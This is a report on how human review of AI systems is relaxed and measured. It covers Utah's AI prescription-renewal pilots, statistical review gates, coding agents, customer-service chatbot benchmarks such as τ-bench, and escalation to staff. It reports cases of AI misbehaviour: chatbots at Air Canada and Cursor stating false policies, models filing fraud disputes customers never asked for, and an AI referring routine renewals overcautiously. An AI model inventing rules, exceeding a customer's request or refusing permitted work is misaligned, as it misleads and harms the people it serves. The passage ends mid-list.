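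Reviewing 250 patients across about 190 medicines averages little more than one patient per medicine. Most will probably ask for common drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol or depression. If 2% of them take the blood thinner apixaban, physicians will review five of those patients before the AI may renew it without advance approval. Counting reviews separately for each drug class, or at least for the riskier ones, would be a better test.

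Doctronic's agreement also sets no pass mark for its gates, though the company has to report how often physicians agree with the AI. The state can therefore consider how serious the disagreements are as well as how many there are, but it can also accept a disappointing result. Legion's agreement removes most of that discretion by setting the pass mark in advance.

The rule for moving back is weaker still, because no particular result automatically returns the pilot to physician approval of every renewal. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem, and can cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the pilot at any time. A simple rule could restore full review after any serious injury, or whenever agreement in the monthly sample fell below 95%. Doctronic would then have to keep enough physicians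 available to resume full review, which would use up some of the savings.

### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026 the state published figures from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians supported renewal in 97% of cases.

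The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician. Physicians thought 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. At these rates, 1,000 requests would divide roughly as follows.

| The AI's recommendation | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second supported renewal | 43 |
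| Renew | Neither physician supported renewal yet | 22 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

If physicians had reviewed these cases only afterwards, 65 prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy before the first physician asked for more information. The second physician would also have had doubts about 22 of them. Most of those patients might have come to no harm, but a doctor who asks for a blood test before renewing a medicine usually wants it done before the patient takes another 90 days' supply.

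The 97% figure favors the AI because a second physician read only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also read the other 91% of cases and asked for more information in 9% of those, both physicians would have supported the AI in only about 83% of all cases.

Whether a system like this would pass depends on the measure used. Doctronic's 91% would miss both Legion's and Nolla's pass marks, while its 97% would meet Nolla's but not Legion's. The companies prescribe different medicines, so this comparison doesn't rank their software, but a pass mark means little unless the pilot's terms also define what counts as agreeing.

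Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there had been 200 requests, the AI would have recommended about 144 renewals, and the 91% agreement rate would be compatible with a true rate from about 85% to 95%.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the state's medical board, lists the state's independent evaluation as "initiated". It also reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That comparison is sensible because no system can match two doctors who disagree, but doing it properly would require a second physician to read a random selection of cases without knowing what the first had decided.

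In October 2026, the Hungarian news site Origo reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal (*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026). The agreement runs for 12 months from its signing in October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. Doctronic therefore spent nearly all of its first term in the first of three stages. This may be because few patients signed up or because the state was careful. So far, the pilot has tested an AI assistant under full medical review rather than an AI that prescribes on its own.

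### What 250 cases can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)^250

The chance of seeing no errors in 250 cases falls to 5% when the true error rate, p, is about 1.2%. So at the usual 95% confidence, 250 cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of up to about 1.2%. If the service later handled 10,000 renewals a month, that rate would mean about 120 errors a month. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this upper limit, so 1,000 cases without an error would lower it to about 0.3%.

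These limits assume that the cases are independent. Doctronic counts patients, and its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many come back almost at once to renew a second or third medicine. If the software assesses a patient's kidney disease incorrectly, it may get all three renewals wrong. The state also learns less from three correct renewals for one healthy patient than from three for different people.

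Legion's first gate requires agreement above 98%, which allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. If physicians would disagree with 3% of the AI's decisions in the long run, the AI has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. At a long-run rate of 2%, which is just too high, the chance is 44%. The second gate allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests and should stop most systems that pass the first by luck, but by then some of their prescriptions will already have gone out.

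Nolla's first gate is easier to pass because it covers fewer patients and has a lower pass mark. If each patient has one prescription, the AI can pass with up to five disagreements. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 8% would have about an 18% chance of passing. Acne creams are much less dangerous than heart medicines, so a looser test is reasonable.

The rule against missed hard stops is weaker than it sounds, because it tests the software only on patients who have a hard stop, and there may be very few of them among 100 people with acne. If there are five and the software catches them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. The company could learn far more by testing the app on several hundred simulated patients who are pregnant or have another reason not to use the drug.

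Physicians will see even less in the final stage. If seven renewals in a month are faulty and physicians review a random 10%, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the seven is

1 − 0.9^7 = 52%

A 5% sample, which Doctronic's agreement allows, has a 30% chance of including at least one of the seven errors. The reviewer must also notice the error. If physicians catch a third of the errors they review, as in Biro's test of drafted messages, the chance of finding any of the seven in a 10% sample falls to about 21%.

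Reviewing a fixed percentage also provides less information in months with fewer renewals. Ten percent of 10,000 renewals is 1,000 cases, and finding no errors in them suggests an error rate of at most about 0.3%. Ten percent of 300 is 30 cases, and finding no errors in those is still consistent with a rate of up to about 10%. The state could fix this by requiring a minimum number of reviews each month as well as a percentage.

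Severe but rare harm is the hardest to detect at any stage. If one renewal in 2,000 led to a serious injury, the chance of at least one such injury would be 12% in the first 250 cases and 46% in the first 1,250, so the state would more likely than not complete the first two stages without seeing one.

### Why agreement is not the same as safety

The physician who reviews a Doctronic renewal judges it largely on information the AI has collected. Suppose a patient's kidneys have worsened since her last blood test, but she doesn't know it and tells the software she feels fine. If the AI recommends renewal and the physician agrees, the case counts as a success even if the medicine then harms her. In another case, the physician might ask for a blood test that turns out to be normal, which counts as a disagreement although the AI's recommendation was safe.

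In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that Surescripts data mainly show what pharmacies dispensed, whereas a full medical record can include test results and doctors' notes. It also concedes that this missing history matters most in long-term illness, which is the kind of care Doctronic handles.

Physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may also accept it too readily. The state could measure this by having some of them decide before they see the recommendation. It could also give physicians a patient's full record after they have decided, and count how often they change their minds. The second test would show how often the AI and the physician make the same error, which an agreement rate can't show.

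Patient outcomes, such as hospital visits, whether patients keep taking their medicine and blood pressure control, would be a better measure of safety. The state's status page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months and rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. That is mildly reassuring, but Doctronic supplied the analysis of disagreements, and the state learns of an incident only if the company or a patient connects it with the renewal.

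According to the same page, there is no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most outcome measures come in later stages. Starting with safety makes sense, but it means physicians would reduce their checks before anyone knew whether patients were better off. The pilots are also small for measuring outcomes. To detect a rise in hospital visits from 1% to 2% of patients with reasonable reliability, a study would need about 2,300 patients in each of two groups, and Doctronic's first two stages cover only 1,250 patients in total.

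The best argument for the pilot is that it should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get. The *Policy Memorandum* notes that busy clinicians often approve renewals from a queue without much individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. It cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. If easier renewals kept even a few more people on their blood-pressure tablets, that benefit could outweigh some additional errors.

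However, people stop taking medicines for many reasons. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including the price of the medicine and running out of refills. The memorandum also acknowledges that emergency doctors and local pharmacists have information an online questionnaire lacks, such as findings from a physical examination or a memory of the patient. A fair test would compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed in the usual way, including those who gave up and went without.

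### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board, whose members are mostly doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Without that check, the board said, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

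The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It invited the board to examine the pilot's data and future proposals.

The state was right that full review made suspension less urgent. But its reply dealt mainly with the first stage, while the board's objection applies most strongly to the later ones, when patients will take medicines that no physician has yet approved. Having physicians check everything makes the first stage safer, but it doesn't show that they can safely stop. The American College of Physicians rightly urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed them to be safe and effective.

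The criticism changed the pilot. The state's AI office proposed in the *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free telehealth appointment. Patients could refuse both, but the company would record why. The office did not require either, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider and might lose access to the service if it did.

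The office also proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding safeguards for several others. Patients on apixaban and two other drugs that prevent blood clots would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a recent blood test. These sensible changes would give each kind of medicine its own level of oversight. They are also hard to reconcile with the office's claim, in the same document, that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

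A third set of proposals concerned liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals under the pilot. These changes would also give the company more reason to keep physicians checking the renewals.

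According to the state's slides for the board, changes to the pilot include better use of medical records, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug, though HealthDay reports that two were dropped. The AI office and the board have set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare. The board had a larger part in Nolla's pilot, which began in October 2026. Nolla was the first company to meet the board before the state approved its plan, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. Nolla must report any adverse event to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

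Another risk is that the software changes after it has passed a gate. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have judged some of its referrals overly cautious. Fewer needless referrals would help patients, but a tuned system might also approve some requests it had been right to refer. The agreement doesn't count patients separately for each version of the software. The state's AI office has said that it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution. Restarting the count after any change that makes the AI approve more requests would be safer still.

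Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns of a related problem, "scope creep". Once people have accepted an AI system, she says in a TechTarget report, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable diabetes medicines, and months of good results with blood-pressure tablets would be weak evidence of how well it would handle those.

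### How users of coding agents relax their approvals

Programmers who work with AI agents also reduce their checks over time, but without a regulator or a fixed number of reviews to complete first. A coding agent edits files and runs commands, and the user can approve each action or let the agent proceed without approval.

Anthropic found that experienced users approve less but interrupt more, which fits a move to live monitoring. The pattern could also arise because experienced users give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, or because people who had bad results stopped using it. Neither approvals nor interruptions measure how many faults remain in the finished code, just as agreement between a physician and an AI doesn't measure a patient's health.

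Relaxing approval is also less risky in programming than in medicine, at least for routine work. A failed test can reveal a bad edit within minutes, and the programmer can restore the earlier version of the file, whereas a patient may take the wrong medicine for weeks before anyone notices. Utah's pilots also move straight from approval in advance to review afterwards, so no physician will be watching as the AI issues a prescription. A programmer can return to approving every action when the work becomes more dangerous, such as before the agent touches a database of real customers. Doctronic's patients can ask for a physician, but they can't see how often the AI has been wrong.

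## Customer-service chatbots that answer without review

A shop's chatbot usually starts with about as little human review as Utah's pilots would have in their final stage. No employee approves its replies before customers see them, and staff may read only a small sample later. The company relies on testing, built-in limits and complaints instead. These are often enough for routine questions, but they can miss a confident wrong answer about the company's own rules.

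### One refund request, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated conversations to test chatbots that can act on customers' accounts. In one, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. A current chatbot would handle her request in roughly five steps.

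1. The chatbot's language model receives her message, the company's standing instructions and a list of tools, which are small programs it can call. It asks for any details it needs to identify her and the order. An employee could check that it has understood what she wants.
2. It finds the policy. A small shop can put all its rules in the standing instructions, while a bank's chatbot may have to search hundreds of documents. This shop lets customers return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Davis has to choose. An employee could confirm that the chatbot found the right rule.
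3. It looks up her order with a tool that reads the shop's database. The bottle cost $54.04, and the two exchanges would save her $41.64. An employee could compare these figures with the account.
4. It calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her payment method. This step changes the shop's records, so it is the most natural place for an employee's approval.
5. It tells Davis what it has done and gives her both amounts. An employee could read the reply before it goes out.

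Normally nobody makes any of these checks. The tool's code enforces some of the rules. In Yao and colleagues' shop, the tool returns an error if the chatbot enters a payment method that isn't on the customer's account. Other rules exist only in the written policy. For example, the shop requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but a chatbot that skips this step can still process the return.

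The company's own systems can also cause a chatbot to make mistakes. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault in which the database records a change but then returns a timeout error. A chatbot that tries again might issue the same refund twice.

### What stands in for review

Before release, a company can have staff or software play customers and compare the chatbot's actions with the right ones. This finds the mistakes the testers thought of. Shi and colleagues had AI systems build customer-service chatbots from a business's handbooks, emails and recordings, and write their own tests. On conversations the builders had never seen, chatbots built by Claude Opus 5, the best builder, succeeded 23.9% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a reference version written by experts. One reason for the low score was that the builders' tests repeated their own misunderstandings.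 A human developer who misreads a refund rule could easily repeat the mistake in the tests, so someone else should write them.

A company can also limit what the chatbot can grant. If the refund tool rejects anything above $50, no customer can talk the chatbot into paying $500. A limit in code is more dependable than a written instruction, which the model may not follow. But the limit doesn't restrict what the chatbot says, so a chatbot that can't issue refunds can still promise one.

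Some companies have a second model check each reply. Suppose 1% of 100,000 replies are wrong, and the checker flags 80% of those along with 5% of the correct ones. It would flag 800 wrong replies and 4,950 correct ones, so an employee who read all the flagged replies would find a mistake in about one in seven. The checker would also approve a wrong answer if both models used the same outdated policy page.

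Reading a sample of transcripts can reveal problems that no one thought to test for, but it can easily miss rare ones, as can the samples in the last stage of Utah's pilots. Satisfaction ratings collected at the end of a chat can't replace this reading, because a customer who received a wrong answer may still leave satisfied.

Complaints can expose the mistakes that customers do notice, provided they reach someone who can fix the chatbot.

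All these measures may miss a message that the chatbot should have passed on. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives the example of a bank customer who writes that they did not make a transfer. The chatbot might reply politely and accurately without alerting the fraud department. A check for false statements would find nothing wrong, even though the message may have triggered a legal duty to investigate.

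### Measuring reliability with τ-bench

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") is the best-known test of whether a chatbot can complete such requests. Yao and colleagues wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer from written instructions that the chatbot can't see. A task counts as a success only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the replies contain the required information. In Davis's case, the only change must be the return of the bottle, and the replies must include both amounts.

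This scoring is quick and objective but incomplete. A chatbot that returns the bottle without asking Davis to confirm breaks the shop's policy but can still pass.

One successful attempt doesn't show that a chatbot is reliable, because the same model may answer the same request differently next time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. If a chatbot tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

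(c choose k) / (n choose k)

Eight attempts with six successes form 28 pairs, 15 of which contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%.

If a chatbot has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

0.9^8 ≈ 43%

If a chatbot has a 90% chance of handling a request correctly and eight customers make that request, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets the wrong result. Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. That suits someone who can test several pieces of code and keep the best one, but a customer normally gets one attempt.

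The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. If a chatbot always succeeded on 90% of tasks and always failed on the rest, its pass^8 would stay at 90%. Real results fall between the two. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks at the first attempt. If those tasks had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was about 25%, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A company can find those tasks by repeating its tests and send such requests to an employee.

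### Recent scores

Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, has since extended τ-bench. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the customer can also use tools, much as a caller to technical support has to restart their own phone. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added banking tasks and voice calls in March 2026.

| Tasks | What makes them hard | Early score | Recent best |
|---|---|---|---|
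| Shop | Rules on returns and exchanges | About 61% | Above 80% |
| Airline | Rules that vary with fare and membership | About 35% | Above 80% |
| Telecom | Customer must carry out some steps | | Above 80% |
| Banking | Policies spread over 698 documents | 25.5% | 51.3% |
| Voice calls | Noise, accents and interruptions | 30% | 67% |

The early banking score comes from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, which also reports that GPT-5.2 succeeded in all four attempts at a task only 9.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 later scored 37.4% and 20.6% on the same two measures. The 51.3% is Qwen3.8 Max's score in the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored less than a point lower. Artificial Analysis ran its own trials, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap between its scores and Sierra's.

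GPT-5.2 failed about 60% of the banking tasks even when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed. Some models also went beyond the customer's request, such as by filing a fraud dispute when the customer had asked only for a replacement card.

On voice calls, a chatbot that mishears one letter of a name or email address may be unable to identify the caller, and the rest of the task then fails. Voice chatbots' scores on Sierra's *τ-voice* rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, but text chatbots score about 85% on the same kind of task.

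Artificial Analysis dropped the banking tasks from its overall index in September 2026 and replaced them with a broader set of 657 business workflows. It found that GPT-6 Astra fully completed 41.6% of these workflows without breaking a rule. Customer support is only one of the test's six areas, so the figure is at most a rough guide to chatbots.

Some older scores are also less exact than they look. According to a Princeton University results page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Sierra has since corrected many tasks.

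### What simulated customers leave out

Simulated customers are easier to serve than many real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start, pushed back less when something went wrong, and often rated the service more favourably than people did.

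The result also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing this model shifted a chatbot's success rate on the shop tasks by up to nine percentage points. Compared with trials on people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulations overestimated chatbots' success on moderately hard tasks and underestimated it on the hardest. They were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English, so a company with many such customers has particular reason to test its chatbot with real people.

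Yao and colleagues also wrote each customer's instructions so that only one outcome would be correct. Real customers may not know what they want, or may ask a general question and act on the answer days later. τ-bench ends with the conversation, so it can't measure what happens when a customer acts on an answer later.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada did not accept applications after travel, and the chatbot's reply included a link to the page with the correct rule.

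Moffatt also telephoned an Air Canada employee that day, who estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards, so the call did not expose the mistake. Moffatt paid more than $1,600 for two flights and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. The dispute continued until February, when Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chat. Three days later, almost three months after the original answer, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

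British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Under the decision, a customer must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

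Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, or check one against the other. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but had not supplied the relevant ones.

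The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. A refund limit would not have prevented this loss, because the chatbot only gave wrong information and never issued a refund.

The Mondaq commentary notes that the decision, a Canadian small-claims ruling, does not bind US courts, but also that the tribunal needed no special AI law to reach its result. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and the tribunal did not discuss in its reasons how Air Canada had tested its chatbot. A company that could show thorough testing and quick correction might have a better defence.

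How the company presents its chatbot may also matter. According to the commentary, a customer has more reason to rely on a chatbot that addresses them by name inside their account and states a payment deadline than on one that gives opening hours on a public page. A general warning that answers may contain errors helps the company somewhat, but it may not be enough if the chatbot invites important questions and answers them without qualification.

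### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing code, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them emailed customer support, a chatbot signing as "Sam" falsely replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription.

The user posted the reply on Reddit, where other customers complained and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, apologised publicly. He said that customers could use several machines and that an AI support bot had given the wrong answer. He added that a change meant to make logins more secure had probably caused the fault. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

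Cursor learned of the mistake within hours because its customers discuss the product in public. Someone who receives the same kind of answer from a furniture shop might give up. Testing the chatbot against Cursor's written policies might also have missed the mistake, because the customer was asking about a new software fault that no policy covered.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has published some of the most favourable figures for an AI assistant. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna compared this to the work of 700 full-time employees. It also reported that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

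In May 2025, however, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring customer-service staff again so that customers could always speak to a person, but it kept the assistant, which it said still handled about two-thirds of enquiries. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees. All these figures are Klarna's own, and they don't measure how many answers were right.

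In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union disputed this, saying calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It said its original assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors, and that the jobs were not redundant.

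The bank misjudged how much work would remain for people, an error that a test of the bot's accuracy would not have revealed. It did not say that the bot had given customers wrong answers.

### What customers take to a person

There is a strong case for sending chatbot replies without review when questions are simple. If an employee took a minute to approve each reply, a chat with six replies would last six minutes longer, and a customer who wrote at midnight might wait until morning. Review may also cost more than it saves. If 2% of replies are wrong and a 50-cent check again catches 70% of the mistakes, the break-even calculation used earlier gives an average cost of about $36 per mistake, far more than the cost of a wrong answer about whether a shoe comes in blue.

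*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes many customer-service requests as straightforward enough for a simple process that uses few resources. A meaningful share are harder because the customer has several connected goals, gives fallback instructions or wants something that changes the company's records. Mei Davis's request has all three features.

The largest body of evidence here on how customers divide their questions between chatbots and employees comes from a US shoe-shop chain. *Insights from Customers' Chats with Bots and Human Agents* (Astvansh, 2025) analysed the 478,781 chats with usable messages out of 545,987 from September 2020 to August 2021. The retailer introduced its chatbot in December 2020. Of the 438,712 chats that began with the chatbot, 22% went on to an employee. Reading the rest would have taken about 11,400 hours at two minutes each.

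Customers mostly asked about orders, coupons and products. Shipping and payment appeared in employees' messages but not in the chatbot's. Astvansh concludes that customers prefer a person for detailed information, as with shipping, or sensitive matters, as with payment.

That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the retailer may not have equipped the chatbot to discuss payments, in which case customers had to take those questions to a person whatever they preferred. The chatbot was a basic question-and-answer program, and customers could ask for an employee when it didn't understand them. Current chatbots can handle many more requests, so the 22% is a poor guide to how many customers would need a person today. Some of the other 78% may also have given up without getting what they wanted.

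Customers may also object to a company's reason for using a chatbot. Astvansh cites research by Castelo and colleagues, who found that people rate service from a bot lower because they believe the company is saving money at their expense. The effect disappeared when the company shared the savings through a lower price.

Human agents can also make exceptions to policy. In McGill University's *Customer service chatbots are everywhere, but people prefer human agents* (2025), Astvansh points out that an employee might accept a return a day or two after a 30-day limit. τ-bench would count that refund as a failure because the policy does not allow it.

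## How a conversation passes from a chatbot to a person

An employee can accept a late return only if the customer reaches them. When a chatbot answers first, the case has to be passed from the AI to a person, which is called escalation. The transfer itself is called the hand-off. The software may fail to detect that the customer needs a person. Even if it does, the office may be closed, the queue may be long, or the employee may be unable to change anything.

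### What triggers an escalation

The simplest trigger for a transfer is a customer asking for a person. Software can look for phrases such as "talk to an agent", or a language model can recognise the request in other words. A phrase list can miss "is anyone actually there?" and mistake "I spoke to an agent yesterday" for a request. In *ai supported bots being used instead of customer service agents*, a thread on the forum of the UK phone company iD Mobile, one customer advises others to skip their question and type only "Talk to a person". A button in the chat window would remove the need to interpret the customer's words.

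A chatbot may recognise a request for a person and still not transfer the customer. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that keeps track of these requests and uses fixed rules to decide whether a transfer is appropriate. This stops a stray keyword from sending someone to the queue. But the record resets when the subject changes, so a customer who asks for a person about a refund and then mentions a delivery may have to ask again.

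Repeated failure is another common trigger. Software can count how often the chatbot says it doesn't understand, how often the customer repeats a complaint, or how many turns the conversation has taken. Cognizant's *How to time the chatbot-to-human handoff* (2026), a consultancy's advice to telecoms and media companies, says that chatbots commonly escalate after six to eight turns. It warns against rigid caps, because some problems need a person sooner than others. For *Customer outcomes in digital communication journeys* (2025), the UK's Lending Standards Board had 190 mystery shoppers try the webchats of ten banks and lenders. One shopper had to rephrase a question or choose from a list eight times before the chatbot offered a person.

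Counting failures works only if the chatbot signals them. Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumer association, examined customer service at 100 companies for *Chatbots helpen klanten vaak niet verder* ("Chatbots often don't help customers") and found that fewer than half of the chatbots always made clear when they didn't understand a question or had no answer. A fluent wrong answer, like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave about bereavement fares, isn't counted as a failure either.

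A company can also list the topics its chatbot may handle and send everything else to staff. Telecoms companies generally restrict what their AI may do, according to *Consumers using AI to help manage their telecoms services*, a research summary from the UK regulator Ofcom. Customers often change the subject during a conversation, so the software has to keep checking that the topic is on the list.

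Alternatively, the model can decide when to hand the conversation to a person. As with the review threshold for doubtful outputs, it should escalate when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a person's time. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that some models overestimated their accuracy, which would make them escalate too rarely, while others underestimated it. The direction of the error also varied by subject. A company that changes models therefore needs to retest its escalation rule.

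To detect distress, software scores the customer's language. Cognizant suggests watching for phrases such as "This is ridiculous", words such as "always" and "never", and the point at which a polite customer stops saying "please". These cues reveal anger more reliably than trouble. In one of the Lending Standards Board's examples, a customer calmly explains that they have just lost their job and might miss a payment, and the chatbot asks them to try a few key words. Among shoppers who used a chatbot, 57% felt it picked up signs of financial difficulty, compared with 73% of those who chatted with staff. For signs of vulnerability, the figures were 31% and 50%. These figures reflect shoppers' impressions in a fairly small exercise, but they suggest that staff also miss many of these signs.

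A list of sensitive topics would catch some of the calm customers that a sentiment score misses. Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* reports that Dutch regulators proposed such a list in draft guidance in November 2026. Under the draft, questions about illness, debt, death or divorce would go straight to a person.

Finally, a company may want a person to handle high-stakes cases. Account records make valuable customers easy to identify, and Cognizant would send them to an employee even when the chatbot could help. That protects the company's revenue, but a customer on the cheapest tariff may be least able to afford a wrong bill. Legal matters are harder to detect. Software can look for "fraud" or "solicitor", but a bank customer can report a transfer they did not make without using either word. Escalating every message that disputes a payment would be safer but would give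 staff more work.

### What happened after escalation at Alibaba

The most detailed evidence on how escalated conversations turn out comes from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment with 647 customer-service workers there in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI system that answered standard requests, while they still handled other chats themselves. The rest handled all their chats without the AI.

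One monitoring program checked for requests beyond the AI's abilities, and another for frustration. Supervisors could also take over on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the AI's conversations with similar ones that people had handled from the start.

| How the AI's conversation went | Share | Length | Customers back within a week | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
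| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |
| Software found a request beyond the AI | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Software found frustration | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |

Wang and colleagues treat differences in logarithms as if they were percentages. The table converts these differences, so its lengths differ from the percentages in their text.

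When the problem was technical, workers rescued the conversation, though it took some extra time. They did much worse with customers whom the software had flagged as frustrated. These alerts tended to come late in the conversation, and the workers who took over sent about nine messages each, compared with about ten after other escalations. Wang and colleagues think workers put in less effort because the conversation already looked beyond repair.

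That may be part of the explanation, but the comparison is not a fair test of the workers. The matching accounted for a customer's mood at the start, but not for what happened later. The software picked out conversations because the customer had become upset, while many customers in the matched group presumably stayed calm, so some of the gap in ratings would probably have appeared no matter who answered. The case for stepping in early is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment that varied the timing of the alerts.

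Alibaba's arrangement was also a form of live monitoring, since each conversation had a designated supervisor. If a shop runs its chatbot with nobody watching, only the software or the customer can start the handoff to a person.

### From the queue to an answer

*SCOPE* (2026) counts a chatbot's reply as an escalation if it connects the customer with a person through a live transfer, a support ticket for a specialist, a promise that an employee will get in touch, or a link to an immediate live chat. Giving the customer a phone number, an email address or a general support page does not count, because the customer then has to start the contact. Companies can use the word "escalation" more loosely.

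In a real transfer, the software first chooses a queue, usually by topic. A wrong choice means another transfer and often another wait. Staff also have to be available to answer. One of the Lending Standards Board's shoppers kept checking a live chat that became available only after three and a half hours. Under the Dutch draft guidance, staff need not be available day and night, as long as the customer gets an answer within a reasonable time. A chatbot that runs when staff are away should therefore tell the customer when a person will reply, and give that person enough information to begin.

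*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a hand-off record should contain:

- The original request, word for word.
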